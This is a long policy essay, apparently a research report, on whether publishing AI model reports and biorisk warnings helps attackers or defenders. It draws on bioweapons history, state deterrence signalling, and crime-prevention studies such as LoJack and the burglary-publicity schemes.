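Aum Shinrikyo took up biological weapons without prompting from American officials of the late 1990s. It tried to grow and spread the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism between 1990 and 1993, years before Cohen's broadcast. It had far more money than al-Qaeda's programme, and Japanese law gave religious organisations some protection from official interference. Even so, it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, which it released from a building in Tokyo in 1993. Its sarin attack two years later killed 14 people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, though the cult had planned a much deadlier attack.

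Some experts see Aum as proof that private groups can easily make biological weapons, while Leitenberg sees a group that failed despite great interest and effort, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology. A would-be attacker could draw either conclusion. News of the sarin attack reached far more people than news of the failed anthrax work, so would-be attackers may have heard mainly about the success. Published accounts of the failure could correct that impression and discourage some of them.

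Al-Qaeda's more recent writings give other reasons for wanting such weapons. Harmouch quotes senior figures who present them as justified retaliation for American and Israeli weapons, as a deterrent, and as a source of terror even if unused. Al-Qaeda's commentators also noted that COVID-19 had damaged major economies and tied down their armies and police. None of the passages Harmouch quotes gives Western warnings as a reason, though one that a senior leader wrote in 2020 repeats the old belief that the raw materials are not difficult to obtain.

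These texts are propaganda, so they are weaker evidence than private messages of what first attracted their authors. But they do suggest that a group can stay interested for reasons that have little to do with expert warnings. The pandemic probably drew more attention to the disruptive power of disease than model reports ever could.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Warnings and test results also reach people who can reduce the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare the two effects. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it might help people mass-produce fake news. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether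 the same holds for AI research, and grouped the relevant factors roughly as follows:

- **What attackers would know anyway.** They may discover the information themselves or get it from each other. If so, publication gives them little.
- **Whether attackers can use it.** They have to come across the information, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Knowledge of a defence can also help them if it shows how to avoid that defence.
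- **What defenders can do with it.** Publication helps defenders only if they did not already know, enough of them will work on the problem, a good solution exists, and they can put it into effect at a reasonable cost.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but not to find it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". This range differs between parts of a publication. A scientific insight may help only an expert, while a finished tool helps people with hardly any skill. In a model report, naming a permissive model would help almost anyone.

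In 1999 al-Qaeda was probably below the zone for biological weapons. Its leaders could understand the warnings and read the literature, but they could not use either to make a weapon, which is why al-Zawahiri wanted a specialist. A capable AI model might move some groups into the zone by doing part of the specialist's work. Cohen's broadcast could increase the danger only by drawing attention to biology, whereas a report on such a model could also identify a tool that would help a group act on its interest.

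Computer security favours disclosure largely because of the third group of factors. A company can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Biological vulnerabilities are harder to fix. Decades of work have not produced an HIV vaccine, so knowledge that helped someone make a virus as hard to vaccinate against would not lead quickly to protection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

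They were writing about research papers, code and trained models, and not all safeguard results follow the same pattern. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix a gap in its filters for everyone at once, much like a flaw in a website. But the developer can do this without a public announcement, and a private warning could reach most other developers with the same gap.

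An open-weight model that rarely refuses is a harder case because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Naming the model points attackers to it, and defenders can only press for better safeguards on the next release.

The remedies for a high capability score are mostly outside the developer's control and take years to put in place. DNA suppliers and health agencies may also need public evidence of the danger to justify the expense. Publishing a high score therefore has a larger benefit than publishing a gap in a filter, but it also leaves a longer period during which attackers can act on the news and defenders can't.

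Lewis and colleagues give a biological example of a warning that may have been worth its risks. In 2001 an Australian team reported that a modified mouse virus could kill vaccinated mice. Critics feared the report would help someone make a smallpox virus that resists vaccination. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

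Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Lewis and colleagues found in the case of botulinum toxin, a powerful natural poison. In 2013 a team announced a new type that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence from the public for safety, so fewer laboratories could work on a treatment. When others eventually received samples, their results on the antitoxins contradicted the team's. The secrecy had also made a false alarm harder to correct. An AI developer that withholds its biology tests takes a similar risk, because outsiders can't find mistakes in tests they haven't seen.

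Shevlane and Dafoe left out the benefits of openness unrelated to preventing misuse, though they thought these important. One such benefit is accountability, since outsiders can judge a company's conduct only if they know what it is doing. Accountability is one of the main reasons for publishing model reports, so a report that slightly helps attackers could still be worth publishing.

### When the warnings are already everywhere

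Many people doubt that one more report could make any difference. In a widely read essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive has warned that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and newspapers often repeat such warnings. People who want to cause mass harm have probably come across the idea already if they follow the news, and are unlikely to read the appendix of a system card if they don't.

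A general statement that AI might help someone make a biological weapon would have been a real idea hazard ten years ago but is a very small one now. Motive also seems scarcer than awareness. Transformer notes that American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

The reply is weaker for specific facts. It is common knowledge that AI models may be dangerous, but not which model is best at a certain task, which subjects its filters miss, or which competitor refuses least. Bostrom also argues that an idea can still do harm after it is public, because further discussion can make people take it more seriously. Lewis and colleagues point out that the danger of repeating an easily found fact depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and sophisticated, they will have found it already, but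 if they are many and unsophisticated, some would never have found it on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument on different grounds. Contributions that each seem negligible can add up if everyone uses that reasoning to justify publishing. For example, if 30 reports each raised the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points, every developer could call its own effect trivial, but the reports together would raise the chance by 3 points. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

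That is sensible advice for an industry body or a regulator, and it is one reason for shared rules such as the Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers. It is less convincing for a company acting alone, because if its competitors will publish the same information next month anyway, withholding it prevents almost nothing and gives up the benefits of publishing.

The argument that attackers already know about a danger counts against publication as much as for it. If they do know, regulators and health agencies probably do too, and another warning will help these defenders as little as it helps attackers. Defenders would still benefit mostly from new and specific evidence, which is also what an attacker would most like to have.

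Trying to withdraw a warning once it is public can make matters worse. Bostrom points out that an adversary may study an idea more closely after learning that someone wants to hide it, and that banning a book often increases its readership. Lewis and colleagues add that attackers can learn which result experts fear from a public row over whether to suppress it. A developer therefore reveals less by deciding before release what to omit than by deleting a passage after people have noticed it.

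## How states have read publicised biodefence

Governments were deciding how much to reveal about their biological defences long before AI companies faced a similar choice about their safeguards. They most want to discourage other governments, which have intelligence services, scientific advisers and years to study what a rival publishes. Even with these resources, governments have often drawn the wrong conclusion, or at least claimed to. For example, the Soviet Union decided on its largest biological weapons programme within about two years of the United States publicly giving up its own.

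### The argument for announcing readiness

Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, argued that the United States should build defences strong enough to make a biological attack pointless, and should say so. Both had worked on biological defence at the Pentagon.

Parthemore and Weber acknowledged that hostile powers had watched the United States handle the COVID-19 pandemic badly and might decide that disease was a good weapon to use against Americans. But the two thought the failures were largely political and that the technology had worked. South Korea developed one test in two weeks. One vaccine candidate was ready for trials in just over a month, and discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. Genetic sequencing could give early warning of an unfamiliar pathogen. They argued that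 if a government used all these tools well, an attack would do too little damage to be worth the trouble, and an adversary who understood this would not attempt one.

The last step requires publicity. Parthemore and Weber wanted American leaders to say clearly that the tools existed and that the country intended to use them. They also wanted more exercises like Able Response, which the United States and South Korea held between 2011 and 2015, partly to make North Korea question the value of an attack. They offered no evidence of what North Korea concluded from those exercises.

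They wrote that the strategy would be credible only if Americans and their leaders were united and Washington reversed recent cuts. The Biden administration's first defence budget had cut nearly 45% from the Pentagon's main programme for working with partner countries to reduce biological threats. Foreign analysts can read budgets as easily as speeches, and they have more reason to believe the budgets.

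### Why a claim of readiness might backfire

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks announcing readiness could encourage the weapons it is meant to deter. She made the case in an essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), a collection from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Governments exaggerate the threat from other states because they treat a motive and access to biotechnology as proof of a working weapon. The United States started its biological weapons programme in the Second World War partly because it feared a German one. Allied intelligence reasoned that a country with so many skilled biologists must have biological weapons, but Hitler had banned them. In 2003 the American case for invading Iraq relied heavily on a defector's account of mobile weapons laboratories that had never existed.

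The second premise is that strong defences don't exist. A credible defence would need rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, quick production of drugs and vaccines, good coordination within government, and a cooperative public. The pandemic exposed failures in nearly all of these. A defence ministry can run a missile shield by itself, whereas biodefence depends on many agencies, state governments and millions of ordinary people, any of whom may fail to do their part. In 2024 American officials said they could produce 125 million doses of bird flu vaccine within 130 days. At two doses per person, that would protect less than a fifth of the population.

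The third premise is that other governments may mistake defensive preparations for preparations to attack, since both use much of the same equipment and expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this is especially likely if the Pentagon is in charge and uses laboratories overseas. She supports better disease detection and response, but wants a civilian health agency to run them.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a February 1938 speech in which the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, said the country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against anyone who used them first. Voroshilov probably meant to deter an attack, but other Soviet leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion because it implied that the country already had such weapons.

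The first two premises seem well supported, but the claim that weak defences lead to new weapons programmes seems less so. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives no example of a state that started a programme because a rival had overstated its defences. Her American example is of a government that feared a rival's weapons, so it supports her worry about misinterpretation better than her claim that false confidence invites attack.

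### Publicising the difficulty instead

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's alternative is "dissuasion", which means convincing governments and terrorists that they would spend a great deal and probably never get a working weapon. She distinguishes this from denial, which she takes to concern existing weapons, though Snyder's broader sense of denial covers both. Parthemore and Weber want an adversary to expect its attack to fail, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants it to expect to fail much earlier, when trying to obtain a working weapon.

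A government that understands how hard these weapons are to make has much less reason to care about gaps in a rival's defences. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government thinks it has an 80% chance of building a working weapon and that its rival's defences would stop half of all attacks. It would put its overall chance of success at 40%. If it learns that the defences would stop only a fifth of attacks, that estimate rises to 64%. But if it also learns that its real chance of building the weapon is 10%, the estimate falls to 8%.

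Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main barrier to making biological weapons is practical skill, which people acquire slowly and in teams. Secrecy makes this harder because it stops the teams from talking to each other. She reports that the American programme lasted 27 years and cost about $700 million, but produced only a small arsenal of bombs. Its scientists came from leading universities and still needed around 20 years to learn the work. One Soviet institute took five years to manufacture a weapon that another institute had already designed, even with the original team's help. Iraq had meagre results after two decades of work, as did Aum Shinrikyo after six years.

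These records are better evidence than an official's assurance, since several come from programmes that had strong reasons to succeed, but they conflict in places. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the Soviet programme failed to develop new engineered pathogens. However, Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), an article about a history of that programme, describes anthrax that resisted several drugs and microbes that evaded detection. A government looking for encouragement could find it in that article. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also writes that al-Qaeda never set up a laboratory, which conflicts with accounts of its work in Kandahar.

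AI also weakens a government's claim that biological weapons are too hard to make, because AI companies now publish measurements that suggest the weapons are getting easier to make. In 2024 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that language models supply information but not laboratory skill, much of which scientists can't put into words. Since then, models have overtaken the average expert on laboratory troubleshooting questions, as Anthropic's September 2026 results showed. Her point retains some force, particularly for people with little training, because answering questions about an experiment is still easier than doing it.

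### Mixed messages from Washington

The National Defense University's deterrence framework falls between the two camps. After interviewing experts and holding two roundtables, its researchers concluded that relying on denial alone is risky, and criticised the United States for sending unclear messages about how it would respond to biological weapons. They also admitted that it is hard to know how adversaries interpret its messages. Their method could not have solved that problem, because interviews and roundtables can establish what American officials mean to convey but not what officials in Moscow or Pyongyang conclude.

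Diane DiEuliis and James Giordano, who both contributed to this work, explained the objection to denial more fully in March 2026, writing for National Defense University. They pointed out that even the best drugs and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Soldiers and civilians would fall ill in the meantime, so an attacker who only wanted disruption could cause it despite good defences. They favour disrupting weapons programmes much earlier, though they acknowledge that this might drive the programmes further into secrecy.

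The framework's public launch illustrated the messaging problem it complains about. *DTRA, NDU Host High-Stakes Rollout of New Biological Weapons Deterrence Framework* (Tune, 2026), an official account, reports that the panel concentrated on a "denial defense" that would convince adversaries an attack would fail. The main speaker, Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official, threatened punishment, saying that anyone who used biological weapons "will regret their choice". The framework also includes a plan to limit adversaries' access to pathogens and expertise. A government can sensibly do all three at once, but a foreign reader of that account would not learn which one American officials mainly rely on, or what punishment Kadlec had in mind.

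### Soviet disbelief after 1969

The best-documented case of one state misreading another began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States then destroyed its weapons while American and foreign journalists watched. Under signalling theory, this was strong evidence that it had given up the programme, because a government that wanted to keep its weapons would not have destroyed them.

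Soviet officials appeared unmoved. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former weapons facilities that the National Cancer Institute was taking over. According to Zilinskas, the conversion had hardly begun and the building looked much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky later complained that the visit had been superficial. Book presentation slides from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describe the visitors as "dismissive, disdainful".

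The visit came too late to prevent the Soviet decision to build a new biological weapons programme based on genetic engineering, which Zilinskas dates to some time between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union went ahead even though it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in April 1972.

It is less clear how many Soviet officials really disbelieved Nixon. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects. The official Soviet story was that the American work had moved to universities and private companies,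 which a tour of an empty army laboratory could not disprove. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) offers a simpler explanation, that Soviet officials expected the Americans to cheat because they would have done so themselves.

Several people also had reasons to want a new programme whatever the Americans did. The most important was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov saw military funding as the way to catch up. Former colleagues say he remarked that the Communist Party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." His chief military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and wanted to save it from critics in the defence ministry. In the opening chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Yassif, Korol and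 Kane list bureaucratic interests of this kind among the causes of weapons programmes, alongside suspicion of rivals.

Nixon's announcement may have had some of its intended effect. Smirnov's critics thought a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need biological weapons. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision, which rested partly on the view that biological weapons had little military use, might have strengthened their case. That view is close to the message Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to send. The American message failed because Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could argue that genetic engineering had changed what the weapons could do, and that the Americans would surely exploit it.

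American publications helped them make that argument. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a speculative article by a doctor about weapons that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. A similar article in the Soviet press would almost always have had official approval, so Soviet officers were likely to assume that this one did too. Zilinskas has no doubt that Smirnov saw the American article, but he is inferring this. He also mentions a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals found evidence of "genetic weapons" in published US defence budget documents. The 1977 article came too late to influence the original decision, but it shows how closely hostile readers may study a dull official document and how much they can read into it.

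The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, and much of what historians know comes from scientists who were too junior to take part in it. The case therefore can't establish what Brezhnev believed. It does show that honest and expensive evidence can fail to change policy if the officials who interpret it benefit from doubting it.

### Whether American deception encouraged the Soviet programme

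Soviet officials also had a better reason for doubt because American intelligence had been lying to them. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, falsely told Moscow that the United States had kept a hidden biological weapons programme after 1969. The Soviet leadership stepped up its own work in January 1973, at about the time it received this information. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a separate operation in the late 1960s, in which the Army and the FBI used a double agent to mislead the Soviets after Soviet observers had watched an American test in the Pacific.

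Historians disagree more about how much difference the deception made than about whether it happened. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. The Bangor Daily News reports that the false stories may have encouraged Soviet work, including producing more anthrax.

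It is easier to defend the claim that American deception contributed to the Soviet expansion than the claim that it caused it. The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since the 1920s, and it decided to expand before Polyakov's reports about a post-1969 programme could have had much effect. Ovchinnikov's ambitions also explain much of the timing. The earlier operation could have influenced the original decision, and the later one the increase in 1973, but in both cases the evidence is mainly that one event followed another. Still, the deception can only have made it harder for Moscow to believe Nixon, and if it helped to bring about the largest biological weapons programme in history, the Americans got very little in return.

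### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had biological as well as chemical weapons in 1991 and used neither against the American-led coalition. People who favour deterrence by punishment often credit this to President Bush's letter, which many took as a hint of nuclear retaliation. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that they had feared a nuclear response.

One difficulty is that the same letter warned Iraq not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells anyway. Either the threat didn't frighten Saddam Hussein much, or it deterred him from only some of the acts it covered. He may reasonably have expected the Americans to respond more harshly to biological or chemical weapons than to oil fires. Iraqi officials' later statements are useful but not decisive, since it was more flattering to say that a superpower had deterred them than to say that their weapons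 were poor.

Iraq's biological weapons seem to have been poor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the country produced large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin but never found an effective way to deliver them, and that its bombs would have destroyed most of their own contents. This would explain why Iraq didn't use them, but only if its leaders knew. She describes politicians interfering in the programme's technical decisions, and under those conditions bad news may not have reached the top. The weapons' poor quality also doesn't explain why Iraq held back its chemical weapons, which had worked well against Iran in the 1980s.

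Fear of punishment, doubts about the weapons and the coalition's limited aims all still fit what happened.

### Russian and Chinese accusations

Modern Russia's government, by contrast, may understand American biodefence well and misrepresent it on purpose. For more than a decade it has claimed that laboratories in former Soviet states, equipped partly with American money to track disease, are a cover for weapons work. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it used formal procedures under the Biological Weapons Convention to pursue this claim, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that it found few supporters. When Russia asked the UN Security Council that November to set up an investigation, only China voted with it.

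An earlier campaign shows why outsiders shouldn't take such accusations as evidence that the accuser believes them. The Soviet Union and its allies accused the United States of using biological weapons in the Korean War. According to CISSM, internal Communist Party documents from 1953, which emerged decades later, state explicitly that the charge was a fraud. Soviet leaders were addressing other countries and their own citizens, and had not misread American actions.

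Russian and Chinese reactions to the Pentagon's Biodefense Posture Review, which set out American plans in August 2023, are limited evidence of how the two governments read it, because both had already taken a public position on American biological work. A hostile comment from either could mean that the review alarmed that government's officials, or only that it gave them new material to support their existing position. Private documents or changes in the two countries' own military programmes would be much better evidence, but they seldom become public in time to be useful.

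Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that Western experts make these accusations easier to believe when they keep exaggerating how easy biological weapons are to make and what new technology makes possible. Russia, for example, has claimed that the United States and Ukraine were developing weapons to target particular ethnic groups.

### What treaty declarations can do

To reassure each other, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed since 1986 to exchange regular reports on matters such as biodefence research, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. The treaty has no inspectors, so these reports are its only formal means of making members' activities visible.

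In their chapter of the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues at the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, argue that transparency about biodefence helps but can't prevent weapons programmes by itself. They note that governments that knew only a little about a rival's biological work have tended to assume the worst. For example, patchy knowledge of German efforts to infect animals in the First World War stirred several other countries' interest in biological weapons. Fuller information might have calmed some of them.

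As of December 2023, 47 member states had never submitted a declaration, and only slightly more than half had exchanged them in recent years. Some submissions were incomplete or unclear, or didn't match their own summaries. Nobody regularly checks the contents or asks for clarification. A state that wanted to hide a programme could therefore leave it out at little risk, as the Soviet Union would have done, and other states would have difficulty telling its declaration from an honest one.

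Some countries have gone further and invited foreign experts to inspect a facility or review their laws, and 35 countries have been involved in such activities. But the host chooses the reviewers and decides what they see, much as AI companies do with outside evaluators. Georgia opened its main public health laboratory to 19 experts and diplomats in November 2018, but Russian accusations about American-backed laboratories in the region continued.

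Bertherat and colleagues think states also need a way to ask questions and settle doubts without turning every query into a political dispute, and some means of investigating serious allegations and enforcing the rules. They stress that trust affects how people read evidence. If a Western group used satellite images and scientific papers to identify a suspicious laboratory, governments hostile to the West would probably dismiss its findings, however good the analysis.

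Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more hopeful about inspections, arguing that even imperfect ones could disrupt a secret programme. They could do so without convincing anybody, because a government that expected inspectors might have to stop work or move it, losing material and expertise.

### Ambiguous claims about AI

A state's willingness to forgo biological weapons depends partly on whether it thinks others can get them. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that vague claims about AI could weaken states' confidence that others cannot get these weapons, even if the claims turn out to be wrong.

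London's main example is the phrase "emergent abilities", which researchers have used for surprising improvements in larger models. "Emergent" may mean that nobody predicted the improvement, or that something new has come into existence. An "ability" may be a task people can use the model for, or a capacity inside the model, such as reasoning. The modest reading is that a larger model is useful for more tasks than people expected, and the dramatic one is that it has acquired a new power of thought and might design weapons that no human has imagined.

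These readings call for different kinds of planning. If AI only makes familiar threats somewhat more likely, a government can estimate the change and adjust. If AI might create threats that nobody has thought of, a government can't sensibly assign them probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Governments in that position often prepare for the worst case, however unlikely. Some might decide that efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons are hopeless, and others might treat a rival's work on language models as a breach of the ban. Both could feel pressure to arm themselves, or to restrict AI research in ways that violate people's rights.

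London wants researchers to define their claims precisely, test them before publicising them, and reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company evaluates a product it sells. The essay's evidence about models is out of date because it relies on studies from 2024 or earlier, in which models gave little help with biology beyond what the internet already offered and failed at planning once researchers renamed the items in a problem. Newer models are far more capable. But the argument about states doesn't depend on how good models were in 2024, and greater capability makes the extreme interpretations easier to believe.

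The argument applies to model reports. Anthropic's warning of "significant uplift" from Fable 5 could mean that the model helps a novice make a known weapon or that it helps a state invent a new one. The company's later system card separates the two, so a foreign official who read it would be much better informed than one who saw only the headline.

No government is publicly known to have changed its policy on biological weapons because of a model report, so London's concern remains a prediction. The Soviet decision is the closest precedent. The programme's critics argued well that biological weapons weren't worth having, but they lost to people who promised that a new technology had changed everything. Hardly anyone in the leadership understood that technology.

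## What publicised defences did to crime, hijacking and hacking

Historians of state weapons programmes have only a handful of cases to study, and many of the documents are still secret. Car theft, burglary, hijacking and hacking happen often enough that several studies have measured how offenders' behaviour changed when they learned about a defence or a gap in one. These offenders were not trying to cause epidemics, but the studies provide the best available measurements of how many attackers give up, how many go elsewhere, and how soon they use what they have read.

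### Hidden trackers in American cities

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow its signal. In the United States, they recovered 95% of stolen cars that had LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Nothing on the outside of a car reveals the device, so thieves can't avoid the cars that have it, and if theft falls after trackers arrive in a city, every car owner there benefits.

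Ayres and Levitt (1998) estimated the size of that shared benefit in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. Their data, described in the university teaching slides *Lojack*, covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. LoJack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. After it arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year, and that buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

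These effects are surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of a city's cars had a tracker five years after the system arrived. One possible explanation, from the slides, is that a single tracked car can lead the police to an entire "chop shop", a business that dismantles stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have trackers, someone who steals one car for a joyride has a 3% chance of picking a tracked one. A chop shop has a 78% chance of receiving at least one if it handles 50 cars a year, and a 95% chance if it handles 100. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

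Some of the fall in theft therefore came from disruption, and city-wide figures can't show how much came from deterrence. The study's main weakness is that LoJack was not introduced in cities at random. The cities that got it had about 18 car thefts a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 12 across all 57 cities, and unusually high rates often fall on their own. Crime was also changing quickly in those years. Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, so a general fall in crime is an unlikely explanation, but another factor specific to car theft could still have contributed.

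### Publicly known trackers in Mexico

In Mexico, thieves could find out which cars had LoJack because Ford dealers advertised the equipped models in the local media. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install the device free in certain new models in four states that included Mexico City and Guadalajara. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compares thefts in each group of cars before and after the trackers arrived, using insurers' records of every reported theft from 1999 to 2004 and allowing for trends in each state.

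| Cars | Thefts a year before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked models, in states with trackers | 247 | −119 |
| The same models, in other states | 42 | +22 |
| Other models, in states with trackers | 3,873 | −298 (not statistically significant) |
| Other models, in other states | 824 | +42 (not statistically significant) |

The risk of theft fell by 48% for cars with trackers, and rose by 52% for the same models in states without them. The trackers prevented 119 thefts, and there were 22 extra thefts in the states without them, a displacement rate of 18%. The risk for these models rose by 156% in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of the capital of a state with trackers, with no clear rise further away. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that thieves were supplying a market in parts for particular models, so they looked for the same model in the next state and had less use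 for a different car on the same street.

The 18% figure is uncertain. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), a draft of the study, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The published estimates for other models are also very imprecise. In the states with trackers, they are compatible with anything from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more, and an increase of 165 would cancel out the whole benefit.

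The trackers continued to deter thieves even after many of the devices had stopped working. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year for the recovery service, and only 60% did. The risk of theft was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second. Thieves couldn't tell which owners had paid, and may not have known that the service required payment.

Ford gained little from the publicity. The tracked models' market share did not rise, and the company ended the programme in 2006 to cut costs. Customers might likewise not reward an AI developer for advertising strong safeguards.

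The American and Mexican studies differ in much more than publicity, including the police, the thieves and the share of cars with trackers. But economic theory predicts the contrast in their results, because American thieves had to worry about every car, whereas Mexican thieves knew which to avoid. An AI model report is closer to Ford's advertisements because it names the product it describes.

Publicising a protection need not displace much crime if the protection is universal. The European Union required every new car sold from 1998 to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops a thief from starting the engine. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the requirement cut the risk of car theft in the Netherlands by about half on average between 1995 and 2008, after allowing for displacement. Thieves could still target older cars without immobilisers, but fewer of these remained each year.

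### Publicity about burglary prevention

In *The role of publicity in crime prevention*, Bowers and Johnson (2003) tried to measure what publicity adds to a defence. They studied 21 government-funded schemes in northern England that combined measures such as better locks, alley gates and extra patrols. The schemes advertised through leaflets, posters, local newspapers, radio interviews and, in one case, a caravan.

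Schemes with formal publicity tended to prevent more burglaries. The correlation was 0.44, so publicity could account for about a fifth of the variation between schemes. Bowers and Johnson also followed each scheme over 18 quarters. Burglary fell more when publicity increased or more agencies joined, even after allowing for the burglary rate in the surrounding police area. Spending per household made no significant difference.

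With only 21 schemes and many possible explanations to test, some of these results could be due to chance. For example, four of the five most cost-effective schemes ran separate publicity campaigns, but so did 12 of the 21 overall. Five schemes picked at random would include at least four with campaigns about a quarter of the time. The schemes that ran campaigns also had better management and planning on average, so good organisation might explain both the publicity and the results.

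The closest parallel to a safeguard report is Gloria Laycock's evaluation of a project in which residents marked their property so that the police could identify it if it was stolen. Burglary fell in the first year and then began to rise slowly. In June of the second year Laycock published the first year's results, and newspapers and television reported that property marking worked, ignoring Laycock's careful caveats. Burglary then fell almost to zero for the rest of the year. This is a single project, but the timing suggests that news of a favourable evaluation can deter people even when the defence itself hasn't changed.

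### Crime that falls before the defence exists

If publicity has an effect of its own, crime should sometimes fall before a new measure starts. Smith, Clarke and Pease (2002), in *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, looked for this pattern in published evaluations covering 211 sites. Only 52 cases had enough detail to show it, and crime fell early in 22 of them. In the English town of Burnley, for instance, crime started falling a month before the first security camera went up. Most of the fall came with the first few cameras, and the last three-quarters of the cameras added very little.

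The count of 22 out of 52 is weak evidence on its own. Crime figures rise and fall by chance, so many places would see a fall just before a measure began even if no offender had heard of it. Smith and colleagues list ten possible explanations for early falls, only some of which involve what offenders believed. The others include the police starting work before the official date or learning more about local crime while preparing.

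Bowers and Johnson tested the idea more rigorously by comparing burglary in 42 scheme areas with the rest of each police force's area, which removes most seasonal and regional changes. Burglary in the scheme areas fell significantly in the quarter before work began, to about its average level during the schemes. Counting this early fall raised the estimated number of burglaries prevented in the 21 northern schemes by more than half. The researchers had detailed records of when most of the work in those schemes took place, so work starting early is unlikely to explain the fall. Advance publicity and rumour seem the most plausible explanation, although nobody asked burglars whether they had heard about the schemes.

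Based on these results, Bowers and Johnson suggested publicity that doesn't specify which streets a scheme covers, so that burglars overestimate the risk. Smith and colleagues went further and imagined preventing crime almost for free by having the police announce measures that don't exist. They admitted that this would mean lying and that its ethics were debatable.

One of Smith and colleagues' examples suggests that publicity may need real enforcement to work. In the English town of Stockton, the police put out decoy cars to catch thieves and publicised them only later. Vehicle crime fell more clearly after the publicity, but by then thieves had already seen the police make arrests. They also point out that general anti-crime campaigns, as opposed to news of specific police action in a specific place, have usually had little effect. The evidence on such campaigns is poor, since many of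 those listed in POP Center's *Summary Table of Previous Publicity Efforts* were judged on anecdotes.

### Metal detectors and the move to other attacks

Burglars and car thieves want money, and if a defence stops them, many will look for it another way or give up. Terrorists have political aims, which they can often pursue through several kinds of attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) studied how international terrorists responded when airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in the early 1970s. It used quarterly counts of each type of attack from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical method that accounts for how different types rise or fall with one another.

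Hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. Fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. Enders and Sandler found no noticeable long-term change in attacks on American interests after the Reagan administration threatened tougher punishment under a policy that included two laws in 1984 and an air raid on Libya in 1986.

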